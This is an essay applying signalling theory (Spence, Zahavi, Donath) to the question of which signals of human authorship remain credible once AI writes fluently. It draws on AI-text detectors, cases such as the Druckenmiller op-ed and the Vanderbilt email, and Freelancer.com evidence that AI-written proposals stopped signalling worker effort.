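# Which signals of human authorship can stay credible once AI writes fluently?

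## What would a signal of human authorship have to prove?

A signal of human authorship is anything a writer does or shows so that a reader will believe a person wrote the text. The idea comes from signalling theory, which is used in economics and biology to study when a receiver has good reason to believe a fact that only the sender can see directly. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, credit Judith Donath with bringing the biological version to online communication. Signalling theory distinguishes signals, which senders produce on purpose, from cues, which carry information but weren't produced for that purpose. For example, correct spelling was a cue to a writer's schooling, and it became a signal once job applicants started proofreading to impress employers.

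For most of the history of writing, a fluent page was evidence of a human author's skill and effort, because composing one took practice and time. Large language models, programs that learn from huge bodies of text to continue a passage a word or so at a time, made that inference unreliable. By late 2026, models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 write a well-organised story, op-ed or letter in seconds, for cents. Readers are poor at telling AI fiction from human fiction, according to research featured in Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026). Mehrotra's *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (2026) describes readers who often preferred the AI versions until they learned who had written them. The wording may still contain traces of a machine, but fluency is no longer evidence of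 a human author, because it is at least as common in AI text as in human text.

### The claims inside "a human wrote this"

The sentence "a human wrote this" bundles at least five claims, and any of them can be false while others are true.

The least demanding claim a signal could prove is that a person exists behind the account or byline. The claim that a person typed the text sounds stronger, but it covers only the physical act, so it would be true even of a typist taking dictation.

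The claim that a person chose the ideas and the words is really two claims. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) defines a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including the claims, events and organisation, and its prose as the words that say it. Someone can give a chatbot a detailed outline to write up, or get an outline from a chatbot and write it up alone.

Readers also tend to infer effort or skill, and to confuse the two. A practised writer can finish a good note in four minutes, while a beginner may spend an evening on a bad one.

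Finally, a signal could prove that a person answers for the text. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) defines an author as someone able to defend the work, respond to challenges, revise or retract it, and bear the consequences. By this definition, an author need not have typed any of the text. According to the paper, the human user takes full responsibility for work made with AI, but the public credits some of the good parts to the system. Answering for a text is therefore also separate from getting credit for the skill in it.

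A public case in August 2026 separated the question of who wrote the words from the question of whose argument it was. The *Wall Street Journal* ran an op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller attacking the US Treasury Secretary. Pangram, a commercial detector (software that estimates from the wording alone whether a machine produced a text), rated it 100% AI-generated, and Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (Peck, 2026) includes a statement from the *Journal*'s opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defending the piece. Gigot said that what counted was whether the argument was Druckenmiller's own and whether he had the standing to make it.

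Gigot conceded the wording but maintained that the ideas were Druckenmiller's and that he was answerable for them. Rajendhran and colleagues then ran the op-ed through their own detector, which judges ideas and disregards wording. It estimated a 98.3% probability that the ideas came from AI, above the threshold of 86.3%. They add that a prediction is not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller worked, and Gigot produced no chat logs. The origin of the ideas remains unresolved, but nobody disputed that Druckenmiller exists and stands by the column.

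### Five ways to produce one condolence letter

Suppose Tomas's father has died, and Ruth, who worked with Tomas for years, sends him a letter of a dozen lines. She met his father once, when he insisted she take a bag of pears from his garden.

Ruth may write the letter unaided. All the claims then hold, although Tomas cannot see how long she spent on it.

She may write a clumsy draft that mentions the pears and ask a chatbot to smooth it. The result is a human draft polished by AI. The memory, the decision to mention it, and the effort of finding something to say are all hers. But some of the words are the model's, so Tomas would be wrong to admire her for the phrasing.

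Or she asks the chatbot for a condolence letter to a colleague, deletes a paragraph that sounds like a brochure, and adds a sentence about the pears. The result is an AI draft edited by a human. The idea in the added sentence is certainly hers, but she only accepted the rest, which takes some judgement, though much less than composing it.

She may also copy the chatbot's letter unchanged onto good paper in ink. The claim that she physically wrote it is then true, since every stroke comes from her hand, but the claim that she chose the ideas and words is false.

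Lastly, Ruth may have given an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on her behalf, access to her mail and a standing instruction to keep in touch with old colleagues. The agent reads of the death, writes the letter and sends it. She may first learn of the letter when Tomas thanks her. He can hold her to what it says, because it went out in her name, but she cannot explain a sentence she never read. The agent could have written the same letter from an account that belonged to nobody.

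| How the letter came about | A person is behind it | A person typed or penned it | Chose the ideas | Chose the words | Effort or skill | Someone answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written unaided | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, in unknown amounts | yes |
| Human draft polished by AI | yes | the draft | yes | in part | effort, less clearly skill | yes |
| AI draft edited by a human | yes | the edits | in part | in part | some, in the editing | yes, if she checked it |
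| AI text copied out by a human | yes | yes | no | no | the labour of copying | yes, by signing |
| Text written and sent by an AI agent alone | perhaps | no | no | no | no | only if someone accepts it |

In February 2023, after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, administrators at Vanderbilt University sent an email that is a real example from the middle of this table. The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023) revealed that a note at the bottom attributed the text to ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023) reported that two deans and a graduate student had signed the email, and that one of the deans apologised the next day.

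An essay from the Prindle Institute (2023) found the message's wording unobjectionable and its content sincere, and asked what there was to apologise for. One answer is that the note removed readers' reason to think that any of the three people named had tried to find the words themselves, although all three were real and took responsibility for the message.

### Why the mixed cases are hard

Ruth's polished draft and her edited AI draft could, in principle, end up as the same twelve lines, and then nobody could tell them apart by studying the lines. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanly* that, for finished documents generally, a detector cannot reliably distinguish a human draft that was permissibly polished or translated from an AI draft that a person tidied afterwards. They define writing authenticity as whether a document's production history matches the claims about its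 authorship and AI use.

The two histories leave somewhat different traces. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Actor*, distinguish a text's creator, who supplies its content and logic, from its editor, who revises the wording. They compared how often texts use rhetorical moves such as elaboration or attribution. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, human texts averaged 0.92 against their AI-polished versions and 0.84 against AI-generated counterparts. The creator's habits seem to survive editing. But the scores varied from text to text by about as much as the gap between the averages, so the measure would be weak evidence about a single short letter.

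The strongest models do better, but they also make more mistakes when a person and a model both contributed to a document. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models to judge separately who wrote a document's prose and who supplied its ideas. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly judged who wrote the prose for every fully human document and 96.5% of the fully AI ones. Its accuracy fell to 81.2% where a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the prose.

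Better detectors may close that gap, but they will not settle the disagreement about which texts count as human. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including one set in which the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. The demonstration version of *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for mathematical papers, puts AI-polished passages in the same class as human ones. Ruth's smoothed letter would be AI prose under the first rule and human under the last, even if everyone agreed on what she did.

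Researchers have responded by adding categories. *MixDetect* (2026) describes how they went from two classes of text to three and then four, and proposes measuring AI editing word by word. That represents a mixed text more accurately, but a reader still has to decide which part of the mixture matters.

An experiment by Rajendhran and colleagues shows how much detection results depend on that decision. Seventeen computer science graduate students and faculty wrote 50 stories in person, each working from the outline of an AI-generated story without seeing its text. Pangram flagged 8% of the stories as AI and IdeaLens flagged 68%. In a second test, models wrote documents from full human outlines, and Pangram flagged 92.4% while IdeaLens flagged 6.8%. Both tools may be working correctly, because Pangram tests the words and IdeaLens tests the ideas, and in these documents the words and ideas came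 from different sources.

*Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) makes the more radical argument that a single label, whether "AI" or "human", assumes clear boundaries that creative work doesn't have, and that the human remains the author throughout because selecting and justifying the output are still human acts. The argument is persuasive for the letter Ruth edited. It is a stretch for the one she copied out without a thought, and nobody selected the agent's letter at all.

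### Which claim does the reader need?

An examiner wants evidence of skill, and the relevant skill depends on the exam. In an exam on the French Revolution, a candidate who has a model polish her own draft may still have shown what she knows. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning-Aware AIGC Detection via Alignment and Reinforcement* that academic settings often permit such polishing, whereas generating the text outright may breach integrity rules. But if the exam tests written French, polishing removes the evidence of her skill. Effort hardly matters, since a candidate who finishes early loses no marks.

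A friend wants care, and the quality of the prose hardly matters for that. Radu (2026), in *When Is Emotion “Real”?*, observes that people happily send mass-produced sympathy cards written by strangers. She suggests that a handwritten note means more because it represents time and personal investment.

Experiments on sympathy support this. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) had participants choose between two truthfully labelled decks of responses, "HUMAN" and "AI". Participants preferred the human deck, yet when they did choose AI, they rated its replies as better and even more effortful. So people must want more from sympathy than good wording. However, the human replies in the first three of the four studies came from strangers, so those studies are an indirect guide to what Tomas wants from Ruth. In *I'm Writing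 a Friend's Eulogy. Can I Use AI?*, the etiquette columnist Lizzie Post writes that using AI removes the sender from a personal message, sometimes a lot and sometimes just a bit.

A forum that counts votes or gauges opinion needs one person per account, and who composed the posts matters less. A patients' forum also needs its advice to come from people with the illness. Shulman and colleagues describe people with complex chronic conditions who doubt their clinicians' expertise and turn to others with the same illness. A real person with one account could still paste in a model's advice about a disease she has never had.

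A court wants someone to be answerable for a statement. Lawyers routinely draft the statements that witnesses sign. This works because the witness faces a penalty if the contents are false, even though the witness may not have chosen any of the words.

Even two newspapers can need proof of different things. The *Journal*'s opinion editors wanted a genuine opinion, while editors at the *Financial Times* wanted a particular way of working. In the same month as the Druckenmiller op-ed, Peck reports, the *Financial Times* appended a note to a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann because he had used AI to condense his own longer draft. The newspaper's code prohibits AI in the writing process. Hausmann's use of AI was arguably the lighter of the two, but his was the column that drew a public correction.

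### Four questions for any signal

Since no signal is likely to establish every claim at once, each candidate has to face the same four questions:

1. What does it prove?
2. What does it cost an honest writer?
3. What is the cheapest forgery?
4. Does forgery get cheaper at scale?

Ruth's handwriting proves only that something moved a pen across that sheet of paper, and Tomas will read much more into it. Writing the letter takes her perhaps a quarter of an hour, and is much harder if an injury makes writing painful. The easiest way for her to fake the care behind it is to copy out a chatbot's letter, which takes the same quarter of an hour and saves her only the thinking. In signalling theory, a signal is believable when honest senders find it worth sending and fakers do not. The effort of both therefore matters, as does any penalty the faker can expect if somebody finds out.

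Copying a hundred letters by hand takes a hundred times as long as copying one, so a forger saves no time per letter by making more. A machine that writes with a pen removes that limit, and such machines are much older than chatbots. In 2004 the US Defense Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, acknowledged that he had used an automatic signature machine on letters to the families of soldiers killed in combat, as the Los Angeles Times' *White House Stands By Beleaguered Rumsfeld* reported. He had wanted to reach the families faster. More than 1,000 letters had gone out, according to The Irish Times' *Rumsfeld criticised over condolence letters*, and he promised to sign every future one himself.

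## What makes a signal hard to fake?

Rumsfeld's signature machine made signing a letter equally easy for an official whether or not he had thought about the dead soldier, so the family couldn't tell from the signature whether he had. The economist Michael Spence had worked out the general rule three decades earlier, for job applicants. His rule needs only two inequalities and applies to writing with few changes.

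### Spence's two groups

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) begins with an employer who can't tell how good an applicant is until some time after hiring her. The employer can see some facts about her, which Spence sorts by whether she can change them. Education is a potential signal because she can get more of it, whereas her age is fixed.

Spence's model has two groups of job applicants. Members of Group I produce work worth 1 to the employer, and members of Group II produce work worth 2. The employer pays people what he expects their work to be worth. The cost of education includes the applicant's time and boredom as well as the fees. Getting y units of education costs a member of Group I y, but costs a member of Group II only y/2 because they find studying easier. Spence assumes that education teaches nothing useful for the job, so it can matter only as a signal.

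Now let the employer believe that anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, belongs to Group II. He pays those people 2 and everybody else 1. Nobody will buy an amount between zero and y*, because it costs something and earns nothing, and nobody will buy more than y* either. So each applicant chooses between no education and exactly y*:

- A member of Group I earns 1 without education and nets 2 − y* with it. She stays out if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.
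- A member of Group II earns 1 without education and nets 2 − y*/2 with it. She buys it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. At a threshold of 1.5, studying would net a member of Group I 0.5 and a member of Group II 1.25. Not studying would net either of them 1, so only the member of Group II studies. The employer later sees how his recruits perform, finds that his belief was right, and keeps paying the same wages. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable pattern in which the two types send different signals.

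A signal can sort applicants perfectly and still leave them all worse off. A threshold of 1.9 sorts them no better than one of 1.1, but it costs Group II more. If the groups were the same size and nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, at any threshold that separates the groups, Group I gets 1 and Group II gets less than 1.5 after the cost of the signal. By the same logic, a flawless proof of human authorship could leave honest writers worse off than no proof.

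### What a tool does to the threshold

Next, suppose every applicant gets a tool that cuts the cost of y units of education to y/4. A member of Group I now stays out only if 1 > 2 − y*/4, which means y* > 4, while a member of Group II studies only if y* < 4. No threshold y* satisfies both conditions, so the employer can't use education to tell the groups apart. At a threshold of 3 everyone studies, because doing so nets 1.25 instead of 1, and at 5 nobody does.

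It would be easy to blame the low price, but the price isn't the trouble. Spence gives the general case. If y units cost one group a₁y and the other a₂y, the thresholds that separate them lie between 1/a₁ and 1/a₂. What matters is the gap between the two costs:

| Cost of y units to Group I | Cost of y units to Group II | Thresholds that separate the groups |
|---|---|---|
| y | y/2 | between 1 and 2 |
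| y/2 | y/4 | between 2 and 4 |
| y/3 | y/4 | between 3 and 4 |
| y/4 | y/4 | none |

A tool that halves everyone's costs doesn't harm the signal, because the employer can ask for twice as much education. A tool that helps the weaker group more narrows the range, and one that makes the two groups equal closes it. A language model looks much more like the last two rows than the second, because it saves a good writer some time but gives a poor writer a fluent page that she couldn't have written however hard she tried.

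Even when some level of a signal would separate two groups in theory, that level may not be available. In Spence's original example, suppose education came only in lumps of one unit or three. One unit is too little to deter Group I, and three units cost Group II more than they gain. Writing has a similar problem at the top end. Suppose only a letter of quality 3 would separate the sincere from the rest, but the best letter anyone can write about a colleague's father is a 2. Then Tomas can't ask Ruth for a 3.

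An employer may also keep requiring a signal that no longer gives him any information. Suppose he is sure that anyone without education belongs to Group I, and treats everyone with it as average. With equal groups, the average is 1.5. If one unit of education costs each applicant 0.25 and raises pay from 1 to 1.5, everyone gets it. The employer learns nothing from it, but an applicant who skipped it would be paid only 1. Spence concluded that job requirements can be stable while conveying no information. Cover letters that every applicant generates in a minute could persist in the same way, because anyone who left one out would look careless.

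### Adding the chance of getting caught

Under Spence's two inequalities, a signal is credible when it costs an honest sender less than the benefit of being believed and costs a faker more. In his example, that benefit is 1, the difference between the two wages. At the threshold of 1.5, the signal costs an honest sender 0.75 and a faker 1.5.

The faker's cost has two parts, which Donath sets out in a 2005 draft, *Notes on signaling theory*. One is the cost of producing the signal, and the other is the punishment for a faker whom somebody catches. Anyone can put a siren on a car and drive through a traffic jam, and the siren itself is cheap. Most people don't, because they might be fined or jailed. Since punishment isn't certain, it enters the sum at its expected value:

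cost of faking = cost of producing the signal + (chance of detection × loss if caught)

A penalty for faking can make a signal credible again after a tool has made it easy to fake. In the earlier case where education costs everyone y/4, a threshold of 2 means the signal costs either group 0.5 and brings a benefit of 1, so everyone sends it. Suppose the employer now tests recruits and imposes a loss of 2 on anyone who fails. If the test catches a faker with probability p, members of Group I won't send the signal when 0.5 + 2p > 1, so p must exceed one in four.

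The test will also fail some able people. If it does so with probability f, a member of Group II keeps applying only if 0.5 + 2f < 1, so f must be below one in four. The scheme works when the test catches fakers more often than that and accuses honest applicants less often. If it accuses both equally often, the two groups face the same costs again, and no penalty, however large, will separate them. An AI detector's false positive rate therefore matters as much as the share of AI text it catches.

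A penalty also has to be able to reach the sender. Donath's notes distinguish an immediate penalty, where the receiver spots the deception at once, from a later one, which requires the receiver to recognise the sender again. A third kind, loss of reputation, works only if the receiver can tell other people who the sender was. An anonymous account faces only the immediate kind. Spence confined his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, and in it the cost of the signal replaces the reputation that regular participants have. A columnist with a weekly byline has much more to lose from a lie than a stranger applying for one job.

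Getting caught may not hurt much either, if the sender has an excuse ready. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) describes how speakers phrase things so that they can later deny what they meant, like the driver who suggests to a police officer that they might "take care of the ticket here". Marsili considers this a complication that signalling theory has neglected. A writer who can say that the chatbot only fixed her grammar has a similar excuse, which reduces her expected loss.

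### Does a signal have to be costly?

In many accounts of signalling, a signal is honest because it burdens the sender. The biologist Amotz Zahavi popularised this idea while trying to explain why peahens prefer males with enormous tails. A long, bright tail attracts predators and, he supposed, slows the bird's escape. In *Mate Selection*, Zahavi (1975) proposed that peahens prefer such tails because of this danger, since a male who has survived with one has passed a test that a weaker male would have failed. He described the handicap as "a simple way to exclude bluff", though he also said that his examples were not proof. He later expanded the proposal into a general law, the handicap principle, which holds that signals must burden the sender to be reliable.

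Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists accepted the principle by mistake. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he said vindicated Zahavi. The model shows that honest signals can evolve if each extra bit of display reduces a weak male's fitness more than a strong one's. It depends on the difference between the two males, as Spence's model depends on the difference between workers. It doesn't require the strong male to waste anything, and on Penn and Számadó's reading he invests as efficiently as he can. They conclude that the handicap principle has no theoretical or empirical support, and propose an "honorable retirement" for it. They add that honesty can rest on differences in what signalers gain as well as in what they lose. Someone who can't write, for example, gains little from faking her way into a writers' workshop, because the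 first meeting will expose her.

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, constructed examples in which signals stay honest at no cost, even when the interests of sender and receiver conflict. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, derived a general formula for the trade-offs that keep signalling honest. One term is the cost to an honest sender, which can be positive, zero or even negative, meaning that the signal benefits its sender whatever the receiver does. Other terms determine whether a false signal would benefit its sender. In models that add costs and benefits together, the honest sender's cost is entirely independent of those other terms. The peacock's train is also a poor example of a costly signal, since the 2023 paper cites studies in which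 the train did not hinder movement and males with longer trains took off faster.

The same thing happens in Spence's example if Group II comes to enjoy studying and it costs them nothing. Group I still stays out at any threshold above 1, and Group II will now meet any threshold, so the signal works better than before. Spence noted that enjoying education lowers its cost.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which 196 students in Budapest played a signalling game for money. A computer secretly made each sender high or low quality. All senders wanted a prize worth 1,200 forints, and receivers did best by giving it only to high-quality senders. Senders chose between a weak signal and a strong one. In the version expected to produce honesty, the strong signal cost high-quality senders 200 forints more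 than the weak one, and low-quality senders 1,500 more. The prize was worth more than the first extra cost and less than the second, as the credibility condition requires. In the other versions, the extra cost was the same for both types, either nothing or 1,500 forints.

The researchers separately varied whether an honest sender paid 100 forints for the strong signal, paid nothing or received 100. This affected honesty far less than the difference in cost between the two types of sender. When that difference was present, senders were very honest even if the strong signal earned them money. The experimenters could set the costs directly, which nobody can do for a letter, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that honest people must lose something to be believed.

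Cost still matters, because faking a signal has to be costly. Cronk (2005), in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, finds the label "hard-to-fake" sometimes more useful than "costly". He also distinguishes the cost of getting a message across from any cost that keeps it honest. He points out that a woman may spend a lot on cosmetics, but the expense doesn't prove that she is healthy or young. Requiring handwritten essays has the same weakness, because it burdens honest students almost as much as those copying from a screen.

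### Weights, badges and bare words

Some signals are hard to fake because a person can produce them only by having the quality they indicate. Donath (2007) calls these assessment signals in *Signals in Social Supernets*. Lifting a 500-pound weight is an assessment signal of strength, because a weak person can't do it. Some assessment signals take an honest sender almost no effort. Tigers scratch trees as high as they can reach, and a small tiger can't leave a high scratch. Cronk's human example is speaking a dialect fluently with the right accent, which is effortless for someone who grew up with it and close to impossible for most other people.

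An assessment signal proves only the quality needed to produce it. Donath observes that an expensive car is reliable evidence that its owner is rich but poor evidence that he is attractive, though he may hope people will infer both. Similarly, Ruth's handwriting proves that she spent time, but Tomas wants proof of thought.

Only custom connects a conventional signal to its meaning. Someone filling in an online profile can type 24 as easily as 62, whatever her age. Other people have to keep such signals honest by punishing liars, and animals do this too. Some sparrows have dark chest patches that mark their rank but take few resources to grow. Marsili reports observations of birds harassing, fighting or excluding a sparrow whose patch overstates its strength, and biologists think this stops false patches from spreading.

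Receivers often accept a conventional signal because checking it would take too much effort. Donath's notes compare hiring a professor with hiring a fast-food worker. A university makes the candidate give a talk and face several interviewers, which takes everyone a lot of time and effort and is hard to bluff through. A restaurant manager glances at a form listing previous jobs and rarely checks whether it is true. The form is good enough for a job with high turnover, until too many applicants lie on it.

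If nobody checks a claim or punishes a false one, the claim is cheap talk, meaning that it takes roughly no effort to make whether it is true or false. An example is "I wrote this myself" under an anonymous post. Cheap talk can still inform a listener when the speaker and listener want roughly the same outcome, a classic result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that Számadó, Samu and Takács cite. A statement is also easy to believe when the speaker had no reason to invent it. The note at the bottom of the Vanderbilt email took little effort to type, but it is believable because nobody gains by falsely confessing to having used ChatGPT for condolences.

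Readers and writers have conflicting interests as groups, since some writers want credit they haven't earned. But an honest writer and her reader both want the reader to recognise her as honest. Cronk argues that hard-to-fake signals belong in this kind of situation, where the broad groups have conflicting interests but particular pairs do not.

### When a cue becomes a signal

A cue doesn't need this protection as long as nobody has a reason to imitate it. Mosquitoes find people by the carbon dioxide they breathe out, but people don't breathe out to inform mosquitoes. The same feature can be both a signal and a cue. In Donath's notes, a woman wears furs to show her friends that she is rich, and a robber takes the same furs as a cue that she is worth robbing.

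A cue can stop being reliable once receivers reward it, because people then have a reason to produce it deliberately. A winter tan used to show that someone had the time and money for a holiday in the sun. Then tanning parlours opened, and people who couldn't take such a holiday could buy just the tan. Once people produce a feature deliberately, it has to meet the credibility condition, and many features that were excellent cues immediately fail. As the share of deceivers grows, receivers do worse by relying on the feature, and eventually they ignore it. Fluent prose has lost its credibility in the same way, and producing it with AI is nearly free.

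### How far one feature should move a reader

In Spence's tidy example, education settles the matter. Real features seldom do, so a reader needs a way to give each one its proper weight. The tool is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a feature appears in human-written text with how often it appears in AI text:

likelihood ratio = share of human texts with the feature ÷ share of AI texts with the feature

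Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of human authorship after seeing the feature = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of human restaurant reviews and 5% of AI reviews mention a waiter by name. The likelihood ratio is 6. A reader who thought that half of all reviews were human would start at odds of 1 to 1 that a review is human, and a waiter's name would move her to 6 to 1, or about 86%. On a site where four in five reviews are AI, the likelihood ratio is still 6, but she would start at 1 to 4 and reach only 6 to 4, or 60%.

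Leaving out the waiter's name is weak evidence that a machine wrote a review. The likelihood ratio for a missing name is 70% divided by 95%, or about 0.74, which barely changes the odds that the author is human. A feature's presence can therefore be informative even when its absence means almost nothing.

The ratio also changes as fakers respond. If people who generate reviews with AI notice that readers trust reviews with names, they will ask the model to include one. Once 30% of AI reviews include a name, the ratio is 1 and a name no longer helps readers distinguish human reviews from AI ones. At the opposite extreme, a separating equilibrium, fakers never send the signal and the ratio is infinite.

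A reader can multiply the ratios of several features, turning three modest clues into near certainty, only when each clue adds independent information. One sentence of instructions can make a model include the waiter's name, a complaint about the parking and a child's birthday, so a reader who counts these as three separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident that a person wrote the review.

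### The forger to price

A signal's likelihood ratio depends on what the reader is trying to rule out. Suppose a forum asks new members for a photograph of themselves holding today's date on a sheet of paper, and 80% of honest writers send one but only 1% of AI agents working alone manage to. The ratio against the agents is 80. But a person who plans to paste in a chatbot's posts can take the photograph as easily as an honest writer can. If 80% of these people send one too, the ratio against them is 1. The photograph is good evidence that a person is there, but it doesn't help the forum tell people who write their own posts from people who paste in a chatbot's.

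A signal of human authorship has to be hard to fake for a person working with AI, because the forger is seldom a machine working alone. People discussing how to tell humans from machines often overlook this and treat something AI can't do, such as holding a pen or showing a face, as proof of human authorship. Donath's notes repeat a joke by the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper that a high scratch on a tree would stop being a reliable sign of a tiger's size if little tigers learned to stand on boxes. People find similar workarounds, such as borrowing an impressive car. A person working with AI can supply a hand, a face or an account wherever the model lacks one, so a signal is only as hard to fake as the easiest method available to the two together.

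Someone passing off AI text as her own already has a hand, a face, a passport and perhaps an account with ten years of ordinary posts. She can pass the same checks for a chatbot's text that she could pass for her own. Faking is harder only when a check depends on something she lacks, such as an understanding of the argument she is presenting.

Someone who wants to send thousands of handwritten letters has to hire people to copy them out. If each letter takes a quarter of an hour and he pays $12 an hour, the labour costs $3 per letter. That is too much for a mass appeal in which handwriting raises the average return by $1, but it is trivial for a swindler who expects $50 from each letter. Handwriting can therefore be a credible signal in the first case but not the second, because its credibility depends partly on how much a faker gains from being believed.

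Renting someone's account, unlike writing by hand, costs almost nothing per message in bulk, because the owner hands over the password once and the renter can post from it all year. Renting becomes expensive when the owner needs the account herself and has a fair chance of being caught and losing it, because she will charge the renter for that risk.

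## What happened to job applications when good writing became cheap?

Spence wrote about job applicants, and job applications are also where economists have best measured what happens when a tool makes a signal easy to produce. Much of the evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people hire remote workers for one-off tasks such as repairing a web page. An employer posts a job, and workers reply with a price and a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. The site records every proposal, how long the worker spent on it and whether they got the job. In April 2023 it gave paying members a button that writes the proposal for them, and employers can't see who used it.

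### What a tailored proposal was worth

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on the site between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. To score the proposals, the researchers had Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick answer nine questions about each one with a 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four were about things a worker can reuse, such as clear English and a professional tone. Tailoring counted double, and the total ran from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

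Long before ChatGPT, workers could fake interest by pasting the same proposal into many applications. Galdin and Silbert therefore gave no tailoring points to a proposal that was less than 4% different from another by the same worker. They used click data to measure effort as the time between a worker first opening the job post and submitting her application. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, that time averaged about a minute and a half.

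In that period, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26, a large amount on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers responded only to tailoring, and the qualities a worker could reuse across proposals made no detectable difference. The same worker scored higher when she spent longer on a proposal, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. When Galdin and Silbert controlled for time spent, the link between the score and good ratings shrank by about 41%. Proposals were useful largely because they indicated effort that employers couldn't observe directly.

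Tailoring a proposal took only a minute and a half, but a worker who applied for fifty jobs had to do it fifty times, because a pasted proposal couldn't mention the details of each post. Tailoring was hard to fake because applying for more jobs didn't reduce the time each proposal took.

### After the button

The button removed that cost per letter. Galdin and Silbert compared the years before ChatGPT with the months after late March 2024, when the market had had time to adjust:

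| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 overall, 11.9 with the site's tool |
| Price cut worth the same as one standard deviation of score | $26 | $15 |
| Score when a worker spends longer | higher | higher without the tool, lower with it |
| Does the score predict a five-star rating? | yes | no |

Proposals' scores became more spread out, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but that difference no longer indicated much about the worker. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those that took more time tended to score lower, perhaps because the tool's first draft already scored so high that edits tended to lower the score. Time spent still predicted good ratings after ChatGPT's release, but employers could no longer gauge it.

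Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, treated the launch of Freelancer.com's AI writing tool as a natural experiment. The site introduced the tool without warning, and only for members on plans costing $8.95 a month or more, so the economists could compare how proposals changed among workers with and without access. They measured tailoring by how much a proposal's wording overlapped with the job post's, giving rarer words more weight. Using the tool raised this measure by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had tailored well before gained much less than those who hadn't, so the tool narrowed the gap between them, the kind of change that destroys a signal in Spence's model.

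Employers responded within the first month. In their main estimates, Cui and colleagues find that the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. When choosing whom to contact, employers gave 22% more weight to a worker's reputation score, which summarises past work and reviews. The paper's introduction gives different figures, with the link falling by 51% for callbacks and 79% for offers, and the weight on reputation rising by only 5%. The evidence that tailoring became a weaker signal is therefore firmer than the estimate of how much more employers relied on reputation.

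Workers who didn't use the tool lost out as well. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for proposals written with the tool, but also by 36% for the others. Some of those others were surely written with ChatGPT. Still, a worker who read each post and wrote her own reply now got about a third less benefit from doing so. Employers who had hired on the site before the launch cut the weight they gave tailoring by about half, while new employers cut it by a little over a quarter. This suggests that people who knew what a good proposal used to indicate noticed the change more.

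The 52% compares the months before the launch with the months after, and OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger general model, only a month earlier, so the change can't all be attributed to the button. Galdin and Silbert's timeline suggests that ChatGPT was also partly responsible. Before ChatGPT, three extra points of score raised a worker's chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. That premium began to shrink soon after ChatGPT came out, and fell to about 10% once the button arrived.

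Few users put any work into the tool's drafts. They sent more than three-quarters of them within a minute of clicking on the tool. When a worker spent about three minutes longer on one draft than on another, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.44%. Cui and colleagues warn that the extra time may not be the cause, since people may spend longer on applications for jobs that suit them.

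### A simulated market without proposals

Galdin and Silbert used a model to study whether employers would now hire the wrong people. They assumed, as Spence did, that more able workers find it easier to put effort into a signal. They used prices, effort and hiring decisions from before ChatGPT to estimate how workers varied in ability and in the cost of doing a job. Then they simulated the same market without proposals, so that workers could compete only on price, and employers saw only the price and public facts such as reputation and country.

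In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. One reason is that the public facts accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability. Another is that more able workers tended to have higher costs, so they struggled to compete on price. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers as a group were about as well off, because they paid less for weaker workers.

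These figures are estimates from pre-ChatGPT data, not measurements of what AI did to hiring. Galdin and Silbert left out later data because their method depends on proposals working as signals, and by then proposals apparently didn't. This separates the loss of the signal from everything else AI changed, such as how fast coders work. But the simulated employers learn nothing from proposals, whereas real employers in 2024 still treated a standard deviation of tailoring as worth about $15. The 19% and 14% therefore describe a complete loss of the signal, and the market had lost only part of it.

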